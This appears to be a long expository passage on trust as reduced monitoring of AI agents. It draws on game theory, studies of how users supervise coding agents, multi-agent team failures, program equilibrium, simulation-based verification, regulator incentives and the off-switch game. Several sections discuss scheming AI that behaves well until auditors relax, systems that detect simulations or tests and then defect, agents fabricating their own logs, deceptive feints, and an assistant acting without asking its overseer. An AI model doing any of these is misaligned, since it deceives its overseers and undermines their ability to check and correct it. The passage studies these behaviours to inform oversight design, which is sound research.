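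Mistakes change this result. When two tit-for-tat players meet, one accidental defection provokes another, and the pair can keep retaliating for many rounds. A trust-based cooperator misses any mistake in a round it doesn't check. If its partner defects by accident in 2 per cent of rounds, a player that checked every round would have a 61 per cent chance of seeing at least one mistake over 47 rounds. At a checking rate of 0.25, the chance falls to 21 per cent.

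In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the trust-based strategies added most to cooperation when players made mistakes in 2 to 3 per cent of rounds. More frequent mistakes made trust-based cooperation less common and constant defection more common, but trust-based cooperation was still fairly common when mistakes occurred in 5 per cent of rounds.

Overlooking mistakes is sensible only if they are rare enough to tolerate. An agent that spoils 2 per cent of batches gets 98 per cent right, well above the bookkeeper's break-even probability of 0.9, so she would be wrong to stop using it after one bad batch. Not checking keeps her from overreacting in this way, but it also leaves the damage unrepaired, and she loses $400 on each bad batch she fails to notice.

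### What the model leaves out

The model fixes the trust threshold and the later checking rate in advance. Players can copy a whole strategy, but they can't adjust how long they wait before trusting a partner or how often they check afterwards, so the model doesn't show what rates they would settle on. Trust-based defectors also have the same threshold as trust-based cooperators, so they know exactly when a partner starts to trust them. Han and colleagues call this the worst case for trust. They suggest that a real provider would have to spend resources to find out when a customer stops checking, and that customers should make this hard to discover.

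The model also makes defection too easy for the person to catch. Its defector knows when the person has begun to check less but not which rounds the person will check, so at a checking rate of 0.25 it gets caught after about four rounds. Like the simplest inspection game, the model assumes that a check never misses a defection.

Trust cannot recover once a check reveals a defection. Trust-based cooperation returns to tit-for-tat and checks every remaining round, however well the partner behaves, and each check lowers its payoff. In the bookkeeper's count of successes, by contrast, enough sound batches could make up for a bad one. Perret and colleagues note that repairable trust might allow more cooperation, but might also reward a defector that behaves well long enough to regain trust.

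Finally, all the players belong to one population, have similar abilities and copy one another, which doesn't describe people and software agents well. An agent might need almost no effort to check, or might predict how its user's trust will develop. Perret and colleagues propose modelling AI systems as a separate population whose members copy one another but get their payoffs from playing with people.

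They also compare the trust-based defector to a scheming AI system, which behaves well until its auditors relax. The monitoring cost then becomes the cost of an audit. Perret, Han and colleagues (2026) develop the connection with auditing further in *Formalising Trust as Reduced Monitoring in Human-AI Interaction*. Applying the model's numbers to a real audit would require estimates of what such a system gains by defecting and how many interactions remain, and the model supplies neither.

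### People who pay to check

Several laboratory experiments let one player in a trust game find out what the other has done. In Goeschl and Jarke's *Trust, but verify?* (2017), pairs played the game for a limited number of rounds. The working-paper version describes 152 subjects in three groups, which differed in whether trustors could see the trustee's actions and how much monitoring cost. According to Perret and colleagues, people monitored less when they had to pay for it, and less often in later rounds.

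That resembles trust-based cooperation, but the game's known length could also explain it. Information about a partner is useful only for future decisions, and few remain near the end, so a player could reasonably stop paying for information even if her trust had not grown. An experiment with an uncertain end, as in the model, would better separate the two explanations.

In *Trust but Verify*, Schweitzer and Ho (2005) put 210 people in fixed, anonymous pairs for 15 rounds and found that frequent monitoring made them behave more trustingly. Under Perret and colleagues' definition, frequent monitoring is a sign of less trust. The finding is compatible with that definition because Schweitzer and Ho counted how often people relied on their partners. They present monitoring as a way for managers to get "trust-like behavior" from employees who don't trust each other, which matches the model's distinction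 between trust and cooperation.

Checking can also change how the person being checked behaves. Ma, Sanfey and Ma (2020), in *The social cost of gathering information for trust decisions*, point out that a trustee may take a long inquiry into his past as a bad sign about the investor and return less money, or he may conclude that she would be badly hurt by a betrayal and return more. To study how people handle this, they let participants look up a trustee's earlier decisions one at a time before investing. In the model, a check changes only what the checker knows. That may be accurate for a software agent, but a vendor's staff might resent an audit.

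Before fitting the models in *Modeling the Interplay between Human Trust and Monitoring*, Zahedi and colleagues tested whether supervisors' trust and monitoring were correlated. They could test this only because they defined trust separately from monitoring. If a supervisor says she distrusts a robot but leaves it unchecked, perhaps because she is tired, their approach records the mismatch, while measuring trust by reduced monitoring would count her as trusting the robot. They suggest using such models to design systems that guard against complacency, where people stop paying attention to a machine because it usually works.

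### Experienced users of coding agents

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compares how newer and more experienced users supervise the company's coding agent, Claude Code, in ordinary work. By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action, such as editing a file or running a command, but users can turn on full auto-approval.

| | Newer users | Experienced users |
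|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full auto-approval | About 20% (fewer than 50 sessions) | Over 40% (about 750 sessions) |
| Turns that the user interrupts | About 5% (around 10 sessions) | About 9% |

The rise in auto-approval among Claude Code users looks like trust-based cooperation, since people check each action at first and later stop. But they also interrupted Claude Code more often. If they were only checking less, we would expect them to notice fewer problems and interrupt less.

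Anthropic concludes that users supervise agents differently as they gain experience. New users approve every step, so they seldom need to stop the agent halfway, while experienced users let it run and step in when something needs correcting. On this account, good oversight means being in a position to intervene when it matters. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), a study of software developers, similarly describes oversight that starts when developers configure the agent and plan the work, and continues as they verify results.

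The interruption rate is an imperfect measure of how closely people watch. A user who watches closely and sees nothing wrong does not appear in these figures. Not every interruption catches a fault, either. About 32 per cent of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrections, and 17 per cent came when the agent was slow, had stalled or was doing too much. Other users had got enough help, wanted to take the next step themselves or had changed their minds about the task. Experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder work. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that even experienced users let more than 90 per cent of turns run without interruption.

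The rise in auto-approval may have other causes. Claude Code asks for approval by default, so some users may have wanted to give it more independence from the start but taken a while to change the settings. The figures also cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions when Anthropic published the study in mid-February 2026 had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have been more willing to trust the agent to begin with, in which case the increase partly reflects who kept using it.

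Users who approve an action manually may not have checked it. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 64 per cent said they often approved at least one type of action without looking at it closely. If new users of Claude Code do the same, switching to auto-approval reduces checking by less than it reduces manual approvals.

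Developers who carefully reviewed an agent's finished code weren't reliably more careful about its actions. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61 per cent still often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 67 per cent of the others, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. Reviewing code and reviewing actions catch different problems. A command that deletes data or a file read that exposes a password may leave no mark on the finished code, just as the bookkeeper could find every invoice matched correctly and still not know that her agent had copied the suppliers' bank details elsewhere.

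Wu and colleagues found no sign that developers who gave their agents more independence used more safeguards of other kinds, as would be expected if experienced users were replacing one kind of checking with another. None of the 110 comparisons between independence and the use of safeguards showed a significant link. The researchers also compared independence in 11 kinds of work with approval habits for seven types of action, and in 48 of the 77 combinations, more independence went with more approval without close review. Only 20 per cent of the developers logged or audited agents' actions, although 57 per cent said they watched the output and intervened when needed.

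Both studies fit a mixture of the two explanations. Experienced users intervene more, so they haven't stopped paying attention, but they probably check individual actions less without making up for it elsewhere. Measuring how much time people spend watching would settle the question, but neither study did this. The survey also relies on developers' self-reports from a single point in time, so it can't show whether their habits followed from the system's record of good behaviour.

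Some of the survey's results don't fit the idea that people reduce checking only in response to evidence. Of the developers who knew of at least one security or privacy problem involving agents, 70 per cent approved actions without close review, compared with 43 per cent of those who knew of none. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long the developers had used agents. Differences between developers also explained 27.6 per cent of the variation in how much independence agents received, while differences between kinds of work explained only 2.1 per cent.

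The survey does support the model's assumption that checking takes effort. Although 83 per cent of developers said that agents reduced their workload, 63 per cent rated at least five of ten supervision tasks as very or extremely demanding. When developers were asked what would persuade them to give agents more independence, more than half of the responses were requests for firm limits, visible actions or reversible effects. Developers can check visible actions more easily, and they lose less from an unchecked mistake if they can reverse its effects.

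Software is also unusually easy to check, because a developer can run it and see whether it works. Anthropic expects people to move away from step-by-step approval more slowly, or in a different way, in fields where checking a result takes as much expertise as producing it. Reconciling invoices falls between the two, because the bookkeeper can check any match, but only with the delivery note.

### Agents that check less in teams

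Machines can also check too little when they work together. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) gave the same tasks to a single Claude agent and to a team of nine, in which a project manager divided the work among eight coders. One task was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 a patient.

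No program could meet both the safety and cost requirements on the test records. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, and 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis. Treating only the 27 needed to catch 95 per cent of the sepsis cases would bring the average cost to $1,445 per patient, which was over the limit. The agents had to choose between safety and cost, and the teams gave up more safety than the single agents did. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview model, the detection rate of the team's programs was 59 percentage points lower than that of the single agent's. With the less capable Sonnet 4.6, the gap was about 1 point.

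More capable models didn't always have larger gaps. On a second task, recommending news articles while avoiding misinformation, Mythos Preview had a gap of 3 points, and the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17. Testing a single agent, or a team on a different task, would have predicted either result poorly.

To find out why the teams did worse, Srinivasan and colleagues had a language model read the transcripts. It recorded whether any agent had tested the complete program on real data, noticed harm to patients and tried to fix it. They then estimated how much of the gap on the sepsis task remained after accounting for each behaviour in turn.

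| Behaviours accounted for | Single agent's lead over the team |
|---|---|
| None | 24.1 points |
| Testing | 18.4 points |
| Testing and noticing harm | 16.8 points |
| Testing, noticing harm and trying to fix it | 3.9 points |

Together, the three behaviours account for 84 per cent of the gap. Less testing alone accounts for about a quarter, and the largest drop comes from attempts to fix the problem. So these teams did worse partly because they checked less, but more because they left known problems to somebody else, which Srinivasan and colleagues call diffusion of responsibility. Diffusion of responsibility explained the results less well on the news task, where the three behaviours consistently accounted for part of the gap only with Opus 4.7.

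A trust-based cooperator checks less because earlier checks went well. Many of the coders kept to their own modules and had no such record, so the low number of checks doesn't show that they trusted one another. A player in a pair who doesn't check knows that nobody else will, whereas all nine agents in a team can complete their assigned tasks and still leave the whole program untested.

Adding reviewers did not reliably help, even when they were told to look for safety problems in the whole system. The most effective measures were making one coder responsible for the safety of the finished program, with authority to change any file, and having the project manager write a safety specification for everyone. The specification seems to have helped by making agents' decisions more cautious; it barely affected how often they tested the program. Srinivasan and colleagues studied only Claude models,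 on tasks designed to put safety and business goals in conflict, so teams built on other models may behave differently.

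## Signals, code inspection and certification

The bookkeeper could check less if she could tell a sound agent from an unsound one before relying on it. Vendors know more about their agents than she does, and the vendor of a sound agent would like her to know that it is sound. But the vendor of an unsound agent would give her the same assurances, so she needs evidence that only the vendor of a sound agent would find it worthwhile to provide.

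### What makes a signal informative

Suppose a sound agent spoils 2 per cent of batches and an unsound one spoils 60 per cent. The vendor of either agent earns $15 on each batch the bookkeeper accepts unchecked. A vendor can offer to pay her $100 for every bad batch. If all bad batches eventually come to light, this guarantee costs the vendor of a sound agent $2 a batch on average, and the vendor of an unsound one $60. The first vendor would still make $13 a batch, while the second would lose $45. Only the first will make the offer, so the two types separate and the bookkeeper can tell which agent is sound.

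Economists call such an action a signal. It separates the types when two conditions hold:

- The trustworthy type gains at least as much from being trusted as the signal costs it.
- The untrustworthy type gains less from being trusted than the signal costs it.

In this example, the guarantee must be more than 15/0.60 = $25 and at most 15/0.02 = $750. If only half of the bad batches are discovered, both limits double, and she can no longer learn anything from a $40 guarantee. The vendor must also be around to pay, because a firm that plans to close next month can promise any sum.

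A signal that costs both types the same can still separate them if one gains more from being trusted. Suppose the vendor of a sound agent keeps a client for 20 batches and earns $300, while the vendor of an unsound agent loses the client after two and earns $30. Only the first vendor will then pay $100 to stage a demonstration. If the demonstration costs $20, both will stage it, and the bookkeeper won't be able to tell from it which agent is sound.

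### Signs that software can copy

Bacharach and the sociologist Diego Gambetta argued that trust is largely a problem of reading signs. A trustor can rarely see honesty or competence directly, so she infers them from signs such as a uniform, a frank manner or a familiar name. People who lack these qualities have a reason to display the same signs, so she has to decide whether to trust the signs before she can decide whether to trust the person. By the separating condition, a sign is good evidence if a mimic would lose more than he gained by showing it.

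Software can easily fake many signs that are fairly reliable in people. A clerk who falsely claims to have read 400 delivery notes must keep the story straight and may look uneasy. A language model can produce a fluent account of the same work, with apologies and expressions of doubt, whether or not it did any. It can also fabricate any log it writes itself. The access log on the firm's own document server is stronger evidence, because the agent has to open a note to create an entry there, although it could still ignore what the note says. A high test score is normally hard to get, but much easier if the vendor trained the agent on the test questions. A cryptographic signature is practically impossible to forge without the secret key, but it proves only which vendor supplied the agent.

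Fearon (2013), in *Strategic dynamics of social mimicry*, builds on Gambetta's work to ask how much imitation occurs when the target can investigate. Each potential mimic pays some effort cost e to imitate, gains v by passing and loses c if caught. When nobody investigates, everyone whose e is below v imitates. An investigation costs the target d and misses a mimic with probability p, and accepting a mimic costs the target l. Investigating is worthwhile when mimics make up more than

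d/[l(1 − p)]

of those who show the sign. For the bookkeeper, d is $40 and l is $400. If her investigations miss one mimic in five, the threshold is 12.5 per cent. As in the inspection game, the share of mimics settles where she is indifferent, so it stays at 12.5 per cent as long as she investigates some vendors but not all. If a bad batch cost her $4,000, it would settle at 1.25 per cent.

The mimics' own costs and gains do not appear in this formula. Cheaper imitation instead forces the target to investigate more often, at the rate

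(v − e)/[(1 − p)(v + c)],

where e is the effort cost of a mimic for whom imitating is only just worthwhile. Let a mimic gain $15 by passing and lose $95 if caught. The bookkeeper must then investigate 11.4 per cent of vendors if e is $5, and 17 per cent if copying is free. Better copying may also make mimics harder to detect, which Fearon's formula treats separately. If her investigations missed three mimics in five, the share of mimics would rise to 25 per cent.

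### Programs that read each other

A program can offer evidence that a person cannot, because others can read its code. Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, considers two players who each submit a program to play a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each program can read the other's text before it acts. Suppose both players submit this one:

*If the other program is identical to this one, cooperate. Otherwise, defect.*

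Let the payoffs be T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0. The two texts match, so both programs cooperate and each player gets 3. If one player submits anything else, the comparison fails and the other program defects, which leaves him with at most 1. Neither player can gain by changing only his own program, so the pair is what Tennenholtz calls a program equilibrium. Cooperation here doesn't require a second round or goodwill. Defecting against a cooperator would still earn 5, but if a player switches to a program that defects, his opponent's program defects too.

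Tennenholtz also proves that program equilibria can produce any feasible outcome that gives each player at least the payoff he could secure if the others tried to minimize it. Fudenberg and Maskin showed that repeated games have a similar range of outcomes. Cooperation is only one possibility in both settings, and two programs that always defect are also in equilibrium.

The cooperative program fails if one player adds a comment or renames a variable, because the texts no longer match and both programs defect, even though both players wanted to cooperate. To avoid this, the players would have to agree on the exact wording beforehand. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, considers such agreement unlikely in practice and proposes a program that responds to behaviour instead. With a small probability ε, it cooperates without checking what the opponent's program does. Otherwise,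 it simulates the opponent's program playing against it and copies the resulting action.

When two such programs meet, each may run the other, which may run the first again, and so on. The chain ends when one of them cooperates without running its opponent, and every program before it copies that choice. With ε at 5 per cent, the chain is 20 programs long on average. An opponent that always defects earns 5 in one game in twenty and 1 in the others, for an average of 1.2, so it would do better to cooperate and earn 3. Oesterheld compares the program to tit-for-tat. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, point out that programs of this kind respond the same way to any two opponents that act alike, even if their code differs.

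Other programs look for a proof that their opponent will cooperate. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) analyses one named DupocBot, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation", which searches for proofs up to a fixed length. No opponent can exploit it as long as its proof system proves only true statements. Critch and colleagues showed in 2022 that two copies of DupocBot both find a proof, and so cooperate, if the length limit is large enough, even though each copy cooperates only after proving that the other will. Duclaux and colleagues have since put the theory into a form that the proof checker Lean can verify.

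Arbitrary programs are much harder to analyse. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) describes a 2013 tournament in which programs received each other's source code. The top three finishers ignored it and played at random. Code also shows how a program will act on its information, but not what that information is. *Commitment games with conditional information disclosure* extends Oesterheld's approach to players with private information, using programs that can conditionally disclose that information.

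### Language models as readers of code

Language models can read programs whose behaviour is hard to prove formally. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, gave models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked them to predict whether each would cooperate in all ten rounds against a partner that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88 per cent of the time when the code's class names gave no hints, and 84.2 per cent when every name was meaningless. The models did significantly worse on strategies that use randomness. The test also covers only one kind of partner, so tit-for-tat and a program that always cooperates get the same label. A trustor who might make mistakes would want to know which she was facing.

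Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had agents built on the model Kimi K2 write programs to play each other. After each set of ten rounds, an agent could read its opponent's last program and rewrite its own. The researchers told some agents only to maximise their payoff, others to maximise it without deception, and others to deceive where it helped. The programs inspected their opponents' code most in the first set and later relied mainly on the history of play. Deceptive agents wrote feints but on average did not do much better than their opponents.

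The researchers ran an evolutionary model on these payoffs to see which kind of agent would spread if agents imitated the successful ones. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a population of non-deceptive agents was stable, but so was a population of deceptive ones. In the Coin Game, where players move around a grid and can take each other's coins, the pure payoff-maximisers took over. Readable code therefore made cooperation possible in the Prisoner's Dilemma without ruling out deception, and did not preserve cooperation in the Coin Game.

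Glass has players write their strategies in plain English instead of code. One player, the dictator, either splits a sum of 60 equally with the other or keeps it all. A language model reads both players' documents and decides what the dictator's strategy requires. Nine strategies played every pairing in both roles. The winner, which shares only with strategies that would share with it, scored 59.1. The strategy that always shares scored 48.1, and the one that always keeps everything came last with 40.4. Glass used Claude Opus 4.6 as the judge, and two other models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, each agreed with more than 96 per cent of its decisions.

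If two players will each share only if the other would, they could consistently both share or both take. The models chose sharing, and Glass attributes this to the judge, not the strategies. The game also makes each document binding, so a player can't promise to share and then take. A vendor's published description of its agent isn't binding in this way. Even the agent's code may reveal little, because most of a language model's behaviour comes from billions of numerical weights that nobody can read as a strategy. The bookkeeper would learn more if the agent wrote an ordinary matching program that she could have someone inspect, and the firm then ran that program.

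Partial information can help too. Duclaux and colleagues give each program a set of probabilities over the programs its opponent may have submitted. Full information gives program equilibrium, and no information gives the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma. Between these extremes, more transparency allowed more cooperation in their experiments. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026), telling language-model agents how similar the other agent's decision-making is to their own can induce them to cooperate. The similarity can be measured, for example, from both agents' answers to a benchmark. The bookkeeper can't use this method, since only the agent has code to read and she has no program for it to resemble.

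### Paying to run a copy first

*Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) studies this one-sided case. Alice can hire an AI system from a company named Bobble to manage her $100,000 in savings. If she hires it and it cooperates, she and Bobble each gain $25,000. If it defects, she loses $100,000 and Bobble gains $150,000. If she declines, both get nothing. Bobble gains more from defection if Alice hires the system, so she declines.

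Bobble now shares enough of the code for Alice to run a copy of the system, at a cost of 7, and see what it will do. She hires the system only if the copy cooperates. Let d be the probability that Bobble has told it to defect. Her average gains are

- 25(1 − d) − 100d if she trusts it without a simulation, and
- 25(1 − d) − 7 if she runs the simulation first.

The simulation saves her 100 whenever the system would have defected, so it is worth its cost when 100d is above 7. At d = 7 per cent, both options bring her 16.25 on average.

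Bobble gains 25 if the system cooperates. If it defects, Bobble gains 150 when Alice trusts it blindly and nothing when she simulates it. Cooperating and defecting therefore give Bobble the same average gain if Alice trusts blindly one time in six. In equilibrium, she simulates five times in six, the system cooperates 93 per cent of the time, and Bobble gains 25 on average. Trust is only partial, but both sides do better than if Alice had declined.

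The same calculation works for other simulation costs:

| Cost of simulating | System defects | Alice's average gain | Bobble's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 23.75 | 25 |
| 7 | 7% | 16.25 | 25 |
| 15 | 15% | 6.25 | 25 |
| 20 | 20% | 0 | 25 |

If simulation costs more than 20, Alice does best to decline. Below 20, lowering the cost makes the system more reliable, but Alice doesn't simulate more often, because her rate depends only on Bobble's payoffs. She would gain still more if she could commit to a rate, as in the inspection game. If she promised to simulate slightly more than five times in six, and Bobble believed her, the system would always cooperate and she would keep about 19.2.

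Kovařík and colleagues prove that simulation, if it takes few enough resources, adds an equilibrium that is better for both players in a broad class of games where lack of trust in the simulated player is the only obstacle to cooperation. The old equilibrium can remain, because if Alice is nearly certain that the system will defect, she declines without simulating it. Simulation can also do harm when cooperation depends on privacy. In one of their examples, two people could profit from a joint business, but one of them must protect his share with a password. If his partner can simulate his choice of password, he expects her to steal the money and refuses to join.

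### Machines that randomise or recognise a simulation

Alice's simulation reveals exactly what the system will do, but if a system chooses at random, a simulation may reveal only the probabilities. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) shows that this can remove the benefit of simulation entirely. In the paper's version of the game, Alice and the robot's owner, Bob, each gain 20 if she trusts the robot and it cooperates. If she trusts it and it defects, she loses 100 and he gains 100. Running a simulation lowers her payoff by 2.

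Alice's break-even probability is 100/120, or 83.3 per cent. Bob can therefore submit a robot that cooperates only slightly more often than that. Once Alice has paid for the simulation, she trusts this robot because doing so is marginally better than declining. But her expected gain is close to zero and does not cover the 2 she has spent. She foresees this and does not simulate, and without simulation she cannot trust the robot.

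The gains return if Alice can also choose partial trust, which limits the robot's access to her money without the robot being able to tell. Under partial trust, Alice and Bob each gain 10 if the robot cooperates, but if it defects she loses 25 and he gains 25. Alice prefers full trust only if the robot cooperates with a probability of at least 75/85, or about 88.2 per cent. Bob wants full trust, so he now has a reason to meet this higher standard. In equilibrium, he submits a robot that cooperates with 88.2 per cent probability most of the time, but 8 per cent of the time he submits one that always defects. Alice simulates the robot about 31 per cent of the time and otherwise gives it partial trust. She gains about 3.4 on average and he gains about 17.2. The bookkeeper could benefit in the same way by relying on an agent only for small invoices, provided the agent can't detect the limit.

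Language models usually choose each word by a random draw, so a simulated copy may act differently from the agent. If the vendor fixes the draws in advance and uses the same ones in the simulation, the bookkeeper can again see exactly what the agent will do. She also needs to give the copy the same invoices and delivery notes, since a different input may produce a different action.

A machine that can tell a simulation from the real interaction causes a more serious problem, because it can cooperate in the simulation and defect afterwards. Language models already recognise many tests. In the Bobble example, if a defecting system recognises a share r of simulations and passes them, defecting earns Bobble 150r on average, even if Alice simulates every time. When r is above 1/6, this exceeds the 25 that Bobble earns from cooperating. Bobble then has the system defect, and Alice should decline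 however cheap the simulation is.

Kovařík and colleagues also note that the other party might supply fake code or change the code after sharing it. The bookkeeper could use a digital fingerprint computed from the software file to confirm that the agent she runs on her own computers is the one she tested. If the agent runs on the vendor's computers, she has to rely on the vendor or on someone who inspects the vendor.

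### Certification and the regulator's incentives

Most users have neither the money nor the skill to test an AI system, so they depend on a regulator or private auditor to do it. Alalawi, Bova and colleagues (2024), in *Trust AI Regulation?*, model this with three populations: users, developers and regulators. Users choose whether to adopt a system, developers whether to follow safety rules, and regulators whether to enforce them. As in the model of trust as reduced monitoring, members of each population copy those who earn more.

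The table gives the payoffs when a user adopts, with values from the paper's simulations. Each party gains 4 from adoption. Compliance reduces a developer's payoff by 0.5, and enforcement reduces a regulator's by 0.5. Punishing a violator reduces the regulator's payoff by another 0.5 and the violator's by 1.5. The fraction of the normal benefit that a user gets from an unsafe system is ε, which is negative if the system does harm.

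| | User | Developer | Regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Developer complies, regulator enforces** | 4 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| **Developer complies, regulator does not enforce** | 4 | 3.5 | 4 |
| **Developer violates, regulator enforces** | 4ε | 2.5 | 3 |
| **Developer violates, regulator does not enforce** | 4ε | 4 | 4 |

If the user refuses, nobody earns anything, but a complying developer and an enforcing regulator still pay their 0.5.

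Users gain by adopting when the share of developers who comply, y, satisfies

y + ε(1 − y) > 0.

If an unsafe system does nine times as much harm as a safe one does good, ε is −9 and y must be above 0.9 for users to gain by adopting, the same break-even probability as in the bookkeeper example. If ε is positive, users gain by adopting even when every developer violates the rules.

Developers gain by complying when the punishment, multiplied by the share of users who adopt and the share of regulators who enforce, exceeds the cost of compliance. With these numbers, the product of the two shares must be above 1/3. But regulators never gain by enforcing, because, as the regulator's column shows, they receive their funding of 4 whenever users adopt, whether or not they enforce. Regulators therefore stop enforcing, and without enforcement developers stop complying, however heavy the punishment.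 Users then refuse harmful systems but accept unsafe ones that still bring some benefit.

Alalawi and colleagues first try paying regulators a reward for each violator they catch. If the reward exceeds the cost of punishing by 1.5 and all users adopt, enforcement is worthwhile only while more than a third of developers violate the rules. When regulators start to enforce, developers comply, which leaves too few violators to make enforcement worthwhile. Regulators then stop enforcing, and the violations return. The bookkeeper and her vendor had the same problem when neither could commit to a fixed choice. This cycle arises when unsafe systems still benefit users somewhat. When unsafe systems harm users, adoption does not last in the simulations of finite populations.

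The second remedy makes users more discerning. They can see each regulator's reputation and adopt only if it enforces the rules. A regulator that doesn't enforce now loses its 4, so it has a reason to keep enforcing even when every developer complies. Adoption, compliance and enforcement are stable together if

- the punishment for violating exceeds the cost of complying, and
- the regulator's funding from adoption exceeds the cost of enforcing.

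Both conditions hold with the values in the table. If enforcement costs 5 instead of 0.5, the second fails. Conditional trust can then leave users worse off, because they refuse systems that would have given them some benefit even when developers cut corners. Alalawi and colleagues therefore argue that governments should build their own capacity to assess AI systems and subsidise organisations that make regulation more effective.

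A good equilibrium may still be hard to reach. When all developers comply, a regulator's funding covers the 0.5 it spends on enforcement only if more than one user in eight adopts. But discerning users will not adopt until regulators enforce, so someone may have to fund the first regulators before any users adopt.

The model assumes that enforcement catches every violator. If audits catch only some, developers discount the punishment accordingly, and with these values audits must catch more than a third of violations to deter developers. Users must also know which regulators do their job. *Media and responsible AI governance* (2025) observes that the earlier work did not explain how users would learn this, and adds commentators who can choose to investigate. *Trust or Check?* (2026) objects that much of the formal work on AI governance treats trust as a single decision to adopt, although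 users can keep learning from experience.

A private auditor can pass for a good one while issuing certificates without running the tests. The bookkeeper would then have the same problem with the auditor as she had with the vendor, and the same kind of guarantee could help. Suppose an auditor earns $20,000 from each certificate and must pay $100,000 if the certified agent fails. It loses money on average if it certifies agents with more than a one-in-five chance of failure, so it has a reason to find out each agent's chance. The payment would have to be $200,000 to lower that limit to one in ten, the most the bookkeeper can tolerate.

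## When the machine should defer to a person

So far the bookkeeper has been unsure about the machine. Suppose instead that the machine has exactly the same goals as she does but lacks information about what they are. A supplier offers a discount for early payment. Paying early is worth 10 to her if she would rather have the discount, and −10 if she needs the cash this month. She knows which is true, but she can't write down every such preference in advance. She now has the hidden type. They have no conflict of interest, but they can still miss a joint gain because neither can act on information that only the other has.

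### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, model this situation with a machine that moves first. Let U be the value of some action to the person. The machine knows only the probabilities of different values of U, and it has three options:

- **Act** without asking, which earns U.
- **Switch itself off**, which earns 0.
- **Propose the action and wait.** The person either allows it, which earns U, or switches the machine off, which earns 0.

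Both parties receive the same payoff. A person who judges without error allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative, so waiting always earns the larger of U and 0. Acting always earns U, and switching off always earns 0. Waiting is therefore at least as good as either alternative whatever U turns out to be, and so it is at least as good on average:

E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0).

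Asking first is strictly better if the machine assigns some probability to U being positive and some to U being negative. Suppose the agent puts the chance that the bookkeeper wants the discount at 0.8. Paying without asking earns 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6 on average. Asking earns 0.8 × 10 = 8 on average, because she stops the payments that would have lost 10. If the agent were 99 per cent sure, asking would still be better, but only slightly, earning 9.9 on average instead of 9.8.

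The argument works only if her answer depends on U. If she answered by tossing a coin, waiting would earn half of 6, and the agent would do better to pay.

### When the person makes mistakes

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car should not offer the toddler an off switch, because the toddler can't judge when to use it.

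Suppose the bookkeeper gives the wrong answer with probability e. Asking then earns

0.8 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.2 × e × 10 = 8 − 10e.

If she errs 30 per cent of the time, asking earns 5, which is less than the 6 from paying at once. Asking is better only if her error rate is below 20 per cent. This threshold equals the agent's own chance of being wrong if it pays without asking, because the possible gain and loss are the same size here.

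Bayes' rule explains the threshold. If she errs 30 per cent of the time and says no, the chance that she wants the discount is still 0.24/(0.24 + 0.14), or about 63 per cent. An agent free to ignore her would pay anyway. Neth (2025) uses this point in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* to distinguish deferring from listening. A machine that defers has to accept the answer, whereas one that listens can still do what it thinks best, so free information doesn't make it worse off on average.

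*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) allows the person's error rate to differ between good and bad actions. If the bookkeeper never approves a payment she doesn't want, the agent should ask as long as she refuses fewer than 25 per cent of the payments she does want. If she never refuses a payment she wants, the agent should still ask when she approves 90 per cent of the unwanted ones, though asking then yields only 6.2. So when people approve without looking, as many users of coding agents do, the agent still has some reason to ask, but gains very little by it.

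Wängberg and colleagues model a mistaken person as someone who sometimes tries to minimise her own utility. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) calls this counterintuitive and instead treats the person's behaviour as a signal from someone with limited rationality. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that people make most of their mistakes when little is at stake. In their model, the machine has more reason to defer when it is less sure what the person wants and when she is more reliable. But designers can't simply make the machine as uncertain as possible, because it would then have little idea which actions to propose.

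### When each side knows something the other does not

In the original game, the person knows everything the machine knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. In one of its examples, a person wants to delete some files, and her assistant has obtained code to do it. She knows which version of the operating system her computer runs, and the assistant knows whether the code is the legacy or the modern type. The four combinations are equally likely, and both parties receive the payoff shown if the code runs, or 0 if it doesn't.

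| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| **Version 1.0** | 3 | −5 |
| **Version 2.0** | −1 | 5 |

Suppose the assistant always asks the person before running the code. On version 1.0, running it earns −1 on average, so she refuses. On version 2.0, running it earns 2 on average, so she approves. Their average payoff over all four combinations is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1.

They do better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. When asked, she still refuses on version 1.0 and approves on version 2.0, and the average rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. This is the best they can do without communicating. The assistant bypasses a perfectly rational person who shares its goal because she would have refused legacy code on version 1.0, not knowing that it was safe.

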